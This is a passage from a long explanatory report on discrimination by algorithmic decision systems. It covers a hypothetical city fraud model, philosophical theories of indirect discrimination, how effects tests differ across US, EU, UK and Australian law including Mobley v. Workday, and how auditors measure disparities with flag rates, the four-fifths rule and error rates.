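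Australia's "robo-debt" system shows how much harm can occur without anyone setting out to hurt a particular group. For six months in 2016 and 2017, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week to people it had identified as overpaid benefit recipients, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. Achiume cites an investigation estimating that 20 to 40 per cent of the letters were wrong, which would mean at least 100,000 errors.

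Achiume argues that Indigenous Australians were harmed most because they receive benefits at higher rates than white Australians and face more barriers to challenging a debt. This is an inference from who receives benefits, not a measured difference in error rates, but it is reasonable. Even if the system was wrong equally often about recipients from every group, a group with a larger share of its members on benefits would get more wrong letters per person.

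Critics of effects tests reply that a bad effect does not show that anyone did wrong. "Racial discrimination" is a serious accusation, and an engineer who built a fraud model in good faith may resent it. The philosophical paper *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that people should generally call an algorithm biased only if its use is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice. Bathaee has a more practical objection to strict liability (liability without fault). If nobody can foresee what a model will do, the threat of paying for the harm can't make anyone take the right precautions.

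The best answer to the objection about blame is to separate the finding of discrimination from the question of who is to blame. The city can restore a claimant's payments and pay what it owes without punishing the engineer, and the claimant needs the rent money whatever the engineer intended. Bathaee's point is strong when a model is first deployed, but it weakens once an audit has reported a disparity, because the city can then foresee that the disparity will continue.

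The permissive standard makes sense for a philosopher looking for a definition of bias that people with very different politics could accept. An auditor working under the Convention has a different task, because the states parties have already agreed on a standard. The audit report would still be fairer to the engineer if it stated the size of the disparity separately from any finding about who knew of it.

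### Quotas and accurate models

An effects test may also push organisations to treat people differently by race. In the best-known example, the American city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because it feared liability for the test's racial effects. White firefighters who had done well on the test sued the city. *What is Indirect Discrimination?* recounts that the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2009, by five votes to four. It held that the city had discriminated by race, whatever its motives. A city worried about its fraud model might similarly make the threshold more lenient for group B until the flag rates matched.

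The Convention does not require equal rates across groups, so the city can defend a disparity instead of removing it. The city can also drop an input that adds little, or change what happens after the model flags someone, without knowing any claimant's ethnicity.

Even if the city matched the flag rates, it could still be criticised. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on the regulation of predictive algorithms, points out that groups can also differ in their false positive rates or in how accurate the predictions are, and that no algorithm can equalise all of these results. A rule against every disparity would therefore prohibit almost every model, which is a good reason to let deployers justify disparities. Some would probably still quietly adjust their numbers if hiding a gap were easier than defending it, so the worry about quotas remains.

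The objection about accuracy is more difficult. If group B has had worse opportunities, its members will tend to have more bad outcomes, and an accurate model will predict this. Eidelson explains that the errors will be unequal too. People in a disadvantaged group are more likely to share characteristics with those who have bad outcomes, so the model will more often wrongly predict bad outcomes for them. It seems unfair to blame the model's owner for inequalities that other people created.

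Much depends on whether the model is really accurate. Eidelson distinguishes forces that distort the data from forces that distort people's lives. A British police database of suspected gang members is an example of distorted data. According to Achiume, 78 per cent of the people in it were black, while by the police's own figures black people made up 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. A model trained on that database could accurately predict who would be listed in it and still be wrong about who is dangerous.

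Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, gives the example of an employer whose model scores job applicants for suitability. Those with high scores later get good reviews and quick promotions, but if the managers who write the reviews favour men, the model has learned those managers' preferences. Kelly-Lyth argues that courts could ask the employer to explain why the traits the model rewards are suitable for choosing staff, instead of accepting predictive accuracy as enough.

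Kelly-Lyth also compares two employers who both suspect that their managers are biased. One replaces the managers' reviews with an algorithmic score, while the other reads about biased algorithms and keeps the reviews. If the score is biased, but less so than the managers were, an auditor who examined only the algorithm would criticise the employer who had reduced the bias. The auditor should compare the model with whatever it replaced, and scrutinise the employer who changed nothing just as closely.

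*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for disparities between similarly qualified people, regardless of intent. The method is meant to avoid blaming decision-makers for relevant differences, such as when an employer receives more qualified applicants from one group. But someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification, and an accurate model may rely on qualifications that one group had little chance to acquire.

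### What makes unintended discrimination wrong

When a model is accurate and nobody meant any harm, philosophers have to explain what, if anything, is wrong with the result. One answer, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017), starts from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept African American workers out of better-paid jobs. The employer was carrying the effects of earlier discrimination into the present, and Hellman calls this kind of wrong "compounding injustice".

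Eidelson sets out two conditions for the wrong. The person acting must make the victim of an earlier injustice worse off, and must take that injustice or its effects as a reason for doing so. A life insurer meets both conditions if it charges a woman more because she has suffered domestic abuse, which predicts a shorter life. An entrepreneur who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery usually meets only the first condition, because the robbery was not the reason for opening.

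Neither condition requires hostility. The city also does not have to be responsible for the original injustice, because *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) separates limits on how people may treat victims from any duty to compensate them.

Eidelson's earlier work explained the wrong done to individuals in some common forms of discrimination as disrespect for their equality or autonomy. That account fits a clerk who despises group B much better than a city that trusted a fraud score. For cases without disrespect, Eidelson relies on "patterned inequality", meaning inequality that follows lines such as race or gender. When race predicts skills or income, people start using race to guess at them. Those who expect to be turned away then have less reason to acquire skills, which strengthens the original correlation. Segregation and stigma make the damage worse.

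Accurate selection reproduces this pattern, so Eidelson's objection would apply even if an employer could pick the best candidates without error. The objection would also apply if the pattern had arisen without wrongdoing, whereas Hellman's account applies only if there was an earlier wrong.

Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. In Eidelson's view, the insurer troubles people partly because it makes life harder for someone already badly off, and partly because profiting from an injustice suggests that the insurer finds it acceptable. Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice and is turned down because of a generalisation about Black candidates in the United States. The decision seems wrong in much the same way, even though there is little earlier injustice to compound. This objection is good where a decision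 rests on race itself, but weaker against Hellman's view of a fraud model that scores each claimant's own income history.

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people in several ways. A policy can treat some people as inferior to others, deny them a good they need to be equals, or take away a freedom to make choices about their own lives. None of these requires a bad motive. A claimant who loses three months' income because of a mistaken flag has arguably lost a good they need to be an equal. This account is less tidy than Hellman's or Eidelson's, but it draws attention to what happens to people after the model scores them.

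Lippert-Rasmussen, the most sceptical of the four, argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that a disadvantage in one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. This argument has limited force here because the Convention protects social security as a separate right, and a claimant can't pay the rent with an advantage in some other area. Lippert-Rasmussen also objects that indirect discrimination compares group averages, while justice concerns individuals. A smaller average gap may not help the worst-off people in group B.

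Lippert-Rasmussen's remaining argument is that indirect discrimination could be unjust in itself only if justice required strict equality, and that this requirement is open to the "levelling down" objection. For example, a city could close the gap in its fraud model by suspending payments to more people in group A, chosen at random. This would help nobody in group B, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would record an improvement. Audits therefore need to report how many people in each group are harmed, as well as the difference between the groups. The argument does not defeat the Convention's test, because that test does not demand strict equality.

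### Direct discrimination that nobody intended

An examiner can also ask what a decision was based on, though the debate so far has treated intent and effect as the only alternatives. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination when dealing with biased algorithms, and that some of this bias is direct discrimination. In European law, direct discrimination means less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, and it requires no intent.

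Weerts and colleagues describe two forms of direct discrimination. In subjective discrimination, a protected characteristic influences a decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Kelly-Lyth notes that under UK law an employee held back by a manager's implicit bias can claim direct discrimination. Judges have no clear way to apply this idea to software. In inherent discrimination, the decision rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, the European Court of Justice treated a refusal based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination for this reason.

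Weerts and colleagues ask whether a model contains such a criterion and whether it used the criterion to treat someone less favourably. Both conditions matter because a model may have data from which it could infer ethnicity without using them to do so. Suppose the fraud model raises a claimant's score for requesting an interpreter in a language that only group B speaks. A lawyer could argue that this is direct discrimination even if the developer saw the input as a sign of incomplete paperwork. The argument might fail, because Weerts and colleagues warn that the European court has applied the idea intuitively and sometimes inconsistently.

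If a model's discrimination is classified as direct, European law generally does not let the deployer defend it as objectively justified. An effects test would allow that defence, so a well-meaning deployer could be worse off when the discrimination is treated as direct.

### Three test cases

The positions differ most clearly over cases where discriminatory intent, unequal effects and inaccurate predictions do not occur together. In the first case, a hostile designer chooses inputs hoping to catch members of group B, but the finished model flags both groups equally often and equally accurately. In the second, the city drops the model and picks claims to check by a fair lottery, which happens to select too many from group B. In the third, the model correctly predicts more misreported income in group B because its members more often have irregular jobs, after employers refused them permanent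 ones for decades.

| Position | Hostile designer, no disparity | Fair lottery, chance disparity | Accurate model, past exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alone | Discrimination | No discrimination | No discrimination |
| Effect alone | No discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| The Convention | Arguable, under "purpose" | No discrimination | Depends on explanation or justification |
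| Hellman | No compounding | No compounding | Wrong if past injustice caused the irregular work |
| Eidelson on disrespect | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong on this ground |
| Eidelson on patterned inequality | No objection | Little objection | Wrong unless the alternative is worse for group B |

An audit of outputs would clear a designer who meant to discriminate but whose model produced equal results for the two groups. The Convention might not, because it also covers purpose, but it requires a distinction or restriction, and it is unclear what that would be if the groups fare equally. The purpose was also that of a private developer's employee, not the city's. Auditors should still read the design documents, because an input chosen out of contempt may do no harm among this year's claimants but a great deal once the city changes the threshold or the population changes.

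The lottery shows why a raw disparity cannot be the only test of discrimination. If the city draws 1,000 claims at random from its 100,000, it should expect about 200 from group B, but roughly one draw in 40 will include 225 or more by chance alone. At 225, group B's claims would be checked at a rate about 16 per cent higher than group A's, for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The excess should disappear over further draws. If it keeps recurring, the lottery probably isn't fair.

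The hardest case is an accurate model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that European discrimination law aims to change an unequal society as well as to stop current discrimination. They call some fairness measures "bias preserving", and as Kelly-Lyth explains, a model that perfectly predicted existing conditions would satisfy them. The fraud model could pass every such measure and still disadvantage group B because of decades of exclusion. Neither looking for intent nor testing accuracy would reveal this, which is a strong argument for examining effects.

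After finding the effect, the city still has to decide what to do about it. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending criteria to approve more Black applicants, some of whom then default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. The fraud model could raise a similar problem. If the city stopped checking irregular incomes, some claimants in group B might build up overpayments and later have to repay them with penalties, so an early check could be kinder.

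An auditor can investigate that possibility with the city's records of debts and repayments. Hellman's account would be harder to apply because the auditor would need to know why each claimant had irregular work. Some were shut out of permanent jobs and others may have preferred self-employment, but a benefits file is unlikely to record the reason.

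## How the Convention's test differs from other discrimination laws applied to AI

People harmed by a model will usually have to sue under a national discrimination law, because the Convention applies to companies only through domestic legislation. Many national laws also have an effects test, but they differ in what disparity a claimant must show, who must prove the reasons for it, and what counts as a defence. The burden of proof may decide the case when neither side can see how the model works.

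### Disparate impact in the United States

American lawyers call discrimination by effect "disparate impact". The Supreme Court first accepted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that this did not matter, because Congress had aimed the employment provisions in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 at the consequences of hiring practices as well as their motives.

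In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that the better jobs went mostly to white people and the cannery jobs mostly to others. The Court held that raw figures like these were not enough, and that claimants had to identify the practice that caused the disparity. It also left them with the burden of persuading the judge that the employer's business reasons were inadequate. Congress reversed that last point in 1991, and a claim that reaches trial now has three steps:

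1. The claimant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule or model that serves the same aim about as well with a smaller disparity.

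An applicant who had to identify which input to a complex model caused the discriminatory effect could rarely complete the first step of a claim. Under an exception in the 1991 law, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

The second step of the American test is stricter on defendants than the test that the International Court of Justice set out in 2024, because an employer must defend the practice that produced a disparity even if it shows that the cause was unrelated to race. In other respects, the American test requires more of the claimant than the Court required of Ukraine, which won its schooling claim without isolating the decision that had caused enrolment in Ukrainian-language classes to fall sharply.

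Courts and agencies have also applied disparate impact to age discrimination, lending and housing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*. Public benefits come under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Federal agencies wrote effects tests into their Title VI regulations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private claimants could not enforce them. As de Kervor and Levine point out, that left only the agencies to enforce them.

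### The European, British and Australian tests

The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) covers social security as well as work, education, health care and housing, so it could apply directly to the fraud model. Under the Directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage". Claimants must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove there was none. The defendant can justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary".

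The European Court of Justice applied this test to an anti-fraud measure in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, while customers elsewhere had meters within reach. The company said it was preventing tampering. The Court accepted this aim but told the Bulgarian court to check whether a less restrictive method would work and whether the harm to the whole district was out of proportion. It was concerned that the company treated every resident as a suspect. A fraud model scores people individually, but if its inputs include postcode, it would still base suspicion partly on where they live.

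Section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 sets a test close to the Directive's. The claimant must show that a practice puts both their group and themselves at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Unlike the Directive, the Act counts nationality as part of race. A British city whose model raised the scores of foreign nationals could therefore face a claim of direct discrimination unless another law authorised the difference. Under the International Court of Justice's reading, the Convention does not cover current nationality.

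In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants alleging indirect discrimination do not have to show why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. Civil servants in the case had to pass a generic skills test before they could be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court said that indirect discrimination law deals with "hidden barriers", and that there is no shame in being asked to justify a practice. The ruling suits opaque models well because an auditor can often measure a disparity long before anyone can trace its cause.

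Under British law, intent still affects the remedy. If a defendant did not mean to discriminate indirectly, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages. This partly answers the objection that effects tests punish people who have done nothing blameworthy.

British public bodies have a separate duty to consider equality when they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. On that reasoning, a city that never tested its fraud model could breach the duty before anyone had measured a disparity.

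Australia's Racial Discrimination Act 1975 is the law closest to the Convention. Section 9(1) copies the definition in Article 1(1) almost word for word, but makes it unlawful for any "person" to discriminate in this way, so it binds companies directly. The phrase "based on" has raised the same dispute in Australia as in the Ukraine case. In a 1998 case about what officials should call the Macedonian language, an Australian federal judge read the phrase as roughly "by reference to", which does not require ethnicity to be the cause of the act.

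Parliament added section 9(1A) in 1990 to cover indirect discrimination expressly. It applies when someone imposes a requirement that is not reasonable in the circumstances, the claimant does not or cannot comply, and the requirement impairs the equal enjoyment of rights by people of the claimant's race or origin. The claimant must prove all of this, including that the requirement is unreasonable. The wording fits a fraud score awkwardly, because a claimant does not "comply" with a model. A lawyer would probably have to argue that the city in effect requires a stable income as a condition of uninterrupted payment.

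| Test | What the claimant must show | What defeats the claim | Who proves the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention, on the Court's reading | Convincing evidence of a disparate adverse effect | An explanation unrelated to the listed grounds | Not settled; the judges disagree |
| US Title VII | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Job-relatedness and business necessity, if no suitable alternative exists | Employer on necessity; claimant on alternatives |
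| EU Race Equality Directive | Facts suggesting a particular disadvantage | Legitimate aim, with appropriate and necessary means | Defendant |
| UK Equality Act, section 19 | Particular disadvantage to the group and the claimant | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Defendant |
| Australia, section 9(1A) | A requirement the claimant does not or cannot meet, and harm to the group's equal rights | Reasonableness of the requirement | Claimant must prove it unreasonable |

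### The Convention in US law

The United States ratified the Convention in 1994 but declared that its provisions were not self-executing, so American courts do not enforce them unless Congress passes a law to implement them. It also accepted no duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its own Constitution and laws required. A benefit claimant in Chicago therefore cannot rely on Article 1(1) in court, nor can a job applicant rejected by a company's model.

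The US government has read the Committee's phrase "unjustifiable disparate impact", from General Recommendation 14, as covering only race-neutral practices that are unnecessary and create statistically significant racial disparities. It has said that US civil rights law already applied this standard. The government's reading of "unjustifiable" is reasonable, but it makes American compliance with the Convention depend on domestic effects tests, which the government has since been removing.

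### The federal retreat from effects tests

In Executive Order 14281 (April 2025), President Trump made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies had to give its enforcement low priority, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the Attorney General was also to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. Changes to the agencies' own rules followed:

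- The Department of Justice (2025) removed effects tests from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The change governs organisations that the department funds.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.
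- The Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 11 June 2026.

The credit rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit to disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center says the rule will make it almost impossible for for-profit lenders to offer them. These programmes resemble the special measures that the Convention expressly permits.

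The Department of Justice justified its rule on the grounds that Title VI does not mention effects, that the Supreme Court has said the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that Congress has never amended it to go further. The department also argued that an organisation may not know about a disparity until it pays for an investigation, and that fear of liability then pushes it to use race to change the result. On this view, auditing a model's effects is one of the burdens a bad rule imposes.

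The argument from the text is strong for Title VI. The complaint about investigations is weaker, because the department is still interested in the same figures. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* notes that the government has signalled it will try to infer intentional discrimination from unequal outcomes.

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, extended the attack on disparate-impact liability to employment. It argued that nearly every job qualification disadvantages some protected group, so employers who fear liability have a constant incentive to make decisions by race, as in the New Haven firefighters' case. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argued that the government also may not pressure private employers to do so. It concluded that disparate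 impact is lawful only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. This resembles the intent-based reading that Judge ad hoc Pocar feared the International Court of Justice had given the Convention.

The Office would therefore accept as a business necessity any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. That would protect almost every machine-learning model, because such models use inputs that help to predict something. An employer could nearly always call an input helpful, even if it disadvantaged a group and added very little accuracy.

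Under the Office's reading, claimants must also identify an "equally effective" alternative. The Office inserts those two words in brackets when it quotes the statute.

### Louisiana v. Callais

The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana congressional map with a second majority-Black district. The state had added the district because a federal judge had held that the Voting Rights Act probably required one. Congress had amended section 2 of that Act in 1982 to cover practices that result in unequal voting rights, partly because critics said intent was too hard to prove.

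The majority held that section 2 creates liability only where the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination in voting, and that Congress can enforce the amendment but cannot change what it prohibits. It also required claimants to separate race from party preference when they analyse how people vote. Ukraine had faced a similar demand to separate politics from ethnicity. Both demands are hardest to meet where political preference correlates with race or ethnicity.

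The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the Office wants the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way. Part of the reasoning would not carry over, because Congress regulates private employers under its power over interstate commerce, so the limits of the Fifteenth Amendment do not apply to them. The objection that liability encourages race-based decisions, which the majority in *Callais* took seriously, could carry over.

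Defenders of effects tests reply that Congress chose them. Brown, Goldstein & Levy, a law firm, accuses the Office of trying to remove a rule that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* makes a similar criticism of *Callais*, because section 2 expressly refers to results. Intent is hard to prove, which helped persuade Congress to adopt section 2's results test in 1982, and it is even harder to prove when decisions are made by opaque software.

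The defenders are more persuasive about Title VII's text, because "business necessity" is hard to read as "convenient". They are less persuasive about employers who quietly adjust their results by race. Title VII forbids this, but an employer may see it as the smaller risk.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Office's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. American job applicants can still sue over a model's discriminatory effects, but they are unlikely to get help from the federal government.

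### Laws written for AI

Two US state laws that took effect in January 2026 differ on whether discrimination by AI must be intentional. Texas prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its statute a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A hiring model with an unintended disparity could therefore be lawful under the Texas AI statute but unlawful in Illinois.

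Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Employers therefore can't excuse a decision by saying the software made it, but a claimant still has to prove discrimination under another rule.

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump objected that the Colorado law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal impact. The word "unlawful" weakens that objection, because a disparity that the deployer can justify under existing law is not unlawful. Legislators could not agree on amendments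 in 2025, so they postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow another session to rewrite it. Deployers in Colorado therefore need to check the current text.

The EU's AI Act (2024) leaves the definition of discrimination to existing law. Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits are high-risk, and their developers must examine training data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The Race Equality Directive applies to these systems regardless of any delay.

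### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024).

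Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. An intent requirement would have ended his federal case there.

Lin also held that Workday could be liable even though it was not the employer. Title VII covers an employer's "agent", and employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. During the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. If agents were not liable, no one would be responsible for this intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about it. As Lin explained in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter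 out older applicants, because it does not take part in choosing whom to hire. The Convention has no comparable rule for companies, so countries deciding how to carry out Article 2(1)(d) could find this part of American law useful.

In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, these claims can cover applicants from other states because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the tools in California. In the same ruling, Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

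The claimants have had more trouble getting evidence. On 1 June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The International Court of Justice expects the party that holds the evidence to co-operate in producing it, but privilege in American law can keep a vendor's own tests from the people the model scored. An auditor whose work is meant for the public should therefore agree beforehand on who will own the results.

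On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse class claims that could include millions of people and to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

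That comparison proves little without rejection rates, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so both outcomes would be expected in each set of employers. It could be damaging if the rates were the same. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

### The fraud model under three national laws

In the earlier example, a city's fraud model counts changes in reported income, and the city suspends payments even though requesting payslips would catch nearly as much fraud. Under the Convention, the city could cite irregular income to explain the disparity.

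That argument would not be enough in the United Kingdom. After *Essop*, a claimant need only show that the practice puts group B at a particular disadvantage, without having to show why. The city would then have to prove that suspension was proportionate, which would be very difficult because the payslip option was available.

In the United States, a claimant would probably lose much earlier. Title VI gives private claimants no right to sue over discriminatory effects, and nothing in the facts suggests intentional discrimination. If the city used a similar model to screen job applicants, Title VII would apply and the claimant could propose a less discriminatory alternative, but the Office of Legal Counsel's reading would exclude an alternative that worked slightly less well than the city's model.

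An Australian claimant could use the payslip option to argue that the suspension was unreasonable. If the court accepted that a stable income was a "requirement", the claim would have a good chance of succeeding.

The results change again if the developer keeps its tests secret and no one knows how much fraud the payslip requests would catch. The British city would probably lose, because it has to prove its defence and has no evidence. In Australia, the claimant has to prove that the requirement is unreasonable, and so would probably lose for the same reason.

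## Measuring a discriminatory effect in a model's decisions

An auditor has to measure a disparity before anyone can explain or justify it, but neither Article 1(1) nor the Court's 2024 judgment gives a formula. The auditor therefore has to choose which outcome to count, which group to compare with and what threshold to apply. Different choices can produce opposite verdicts on the same model.

The city's fraud model flags 6,400 of the 80,000 claimants in group A and 2,800 of the 20,000 in group B. Its flag rate, the share of a group it selects for adverse treatment, is 8 per cent for A and 14 per cent for B.

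### Outcome, comparison group and threshold

Flags are the easiest outcome to count. The city suspends payment to everyone the model flags, so counting suspensions would give the same figures. An auditor could also count only the suspensions of people whose claims were correct, or the weeks those people went without money. If the city takes two weeks to clear a wrongly flagged claimant in group A and six weeks in group B, where letters need translating, the ratio of group B to group A would be three times as large for weeks without money as for wrong flags.

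Comparing the two groups gives a ratio of 1.75 (14 divided by 8) and a difference of 6 percentage points. If the auditor compares group B with all claimants instead, the ratio falls to 1.52, because group B's own flags raise the overall rate to 9.2 per cent.

Comparing only similar files can hide the disparity. Suppose the model flags 20 per cent of people with irregular incomes and 5 per cent of people with steady ones, in both groups. If 60 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A have irregular incomes, the model flags 14 per cent of group B and 8 per cent of group A. An auditor who compared only people with similarly regular incomes would find no disparity. That comparison helps to locate the source of the gap, but it is a poor measure of effect, because group B still has 1,200 more suspensions than it would have at group A's rate.

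"Threshold" here can mean either the score at which the model flags a claim or the size at which a disparity becomes too large to accept. The first affects the second. The table below assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with group B's curve centered just far enough above group A's to produce the current flag rates.

| Cut-off for a flag | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Ratio | Difference |
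|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 2.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 points |
| Current | 8% | 14% | 1.75 | 6 points |
| Loose | 30% | 42% | 1.4 | 12 points |

The strict cut-off has the largest ratio and the smallest difference. A city that wanted to look fair could loosen its cut-off, suspend thousands more people in both groups and report a lower ratio. An audit therefore needs to give the ratio, the difference and the number of people affected.

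### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The best-known threshold for a disparity comes from American hiring guidelines, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 30 per cent of white applicants, hiring fewer than 24 per cent of Black applicants would fall below the threshold.

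Being selected helps a job applicant but harms a benefit claimant, so someone has to decide whether to apply the four-fifths rule to the claimants who are flagged or to those who are not. The model flags 8 per cent of group A and 14 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.57, which is far below four-fifths. If the city instead compares the shares not flagged, 92 per cent of group A and 86 per cent of group B, the ratio is 0.93 and the model passes.

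The rule is almost worthless for a rare harm when used that second way. A model that flagged 1 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would also pass, because the shares not flagged are 99 and 80 per cent, and 80 divided by 99 is 0.81. An auditor should compare the rates of the harm itself.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* objects to equating the rule with the legal concept, because showing a disparity is only the first step in an American claim. The Convention sets no such threshold, so a city could not answer a complaint under it by pointing to a ratio of 0.93.

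The rule may not last much longer in American hiring law either. The Office of Legal Counsel included these guidelines in its June 2026 attack on disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the rescission is planned to take effect in January 2027 and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

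A small sample can produce a large disparity by chance, and the guidelines allow for this by letting agencies look at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. Statisticians test for chance directly, and usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. For all 100,000 claimants, the gap between 8 and 14 per cent is about 26 times the size of a typical chance variation, so chance is not a serious explanation. If the auditor had records for only 400 people in group A and 100 in group B, the same rates would mean 32 and 14 flags. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, so the result would narrowly miss significance.

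Statistical significance does not measure how much harm a gap does. Across the whole city, flag rates of 8 and 8.5 per cent would differ significantly, even though the gap would mean only 100 extra flags in group B. In the 500-person sample, the gap is 12 times as wide but is not significant. An auditor who reported only significance would make the smaller problem look like the larger one.

### Correct flags, wrong flags and missed cases

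Flag rates do not distinguish claims with irregularities from claims without them. Suppose a full investigation of every claim would find irregularities in 3,200 from group A and 1,200 from group B. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait the model is meant to predict, here 4 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
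| Claims with an irregularity | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| Flagged | 6,400 | 2,800 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,920 | 840 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,480 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 10.4% |

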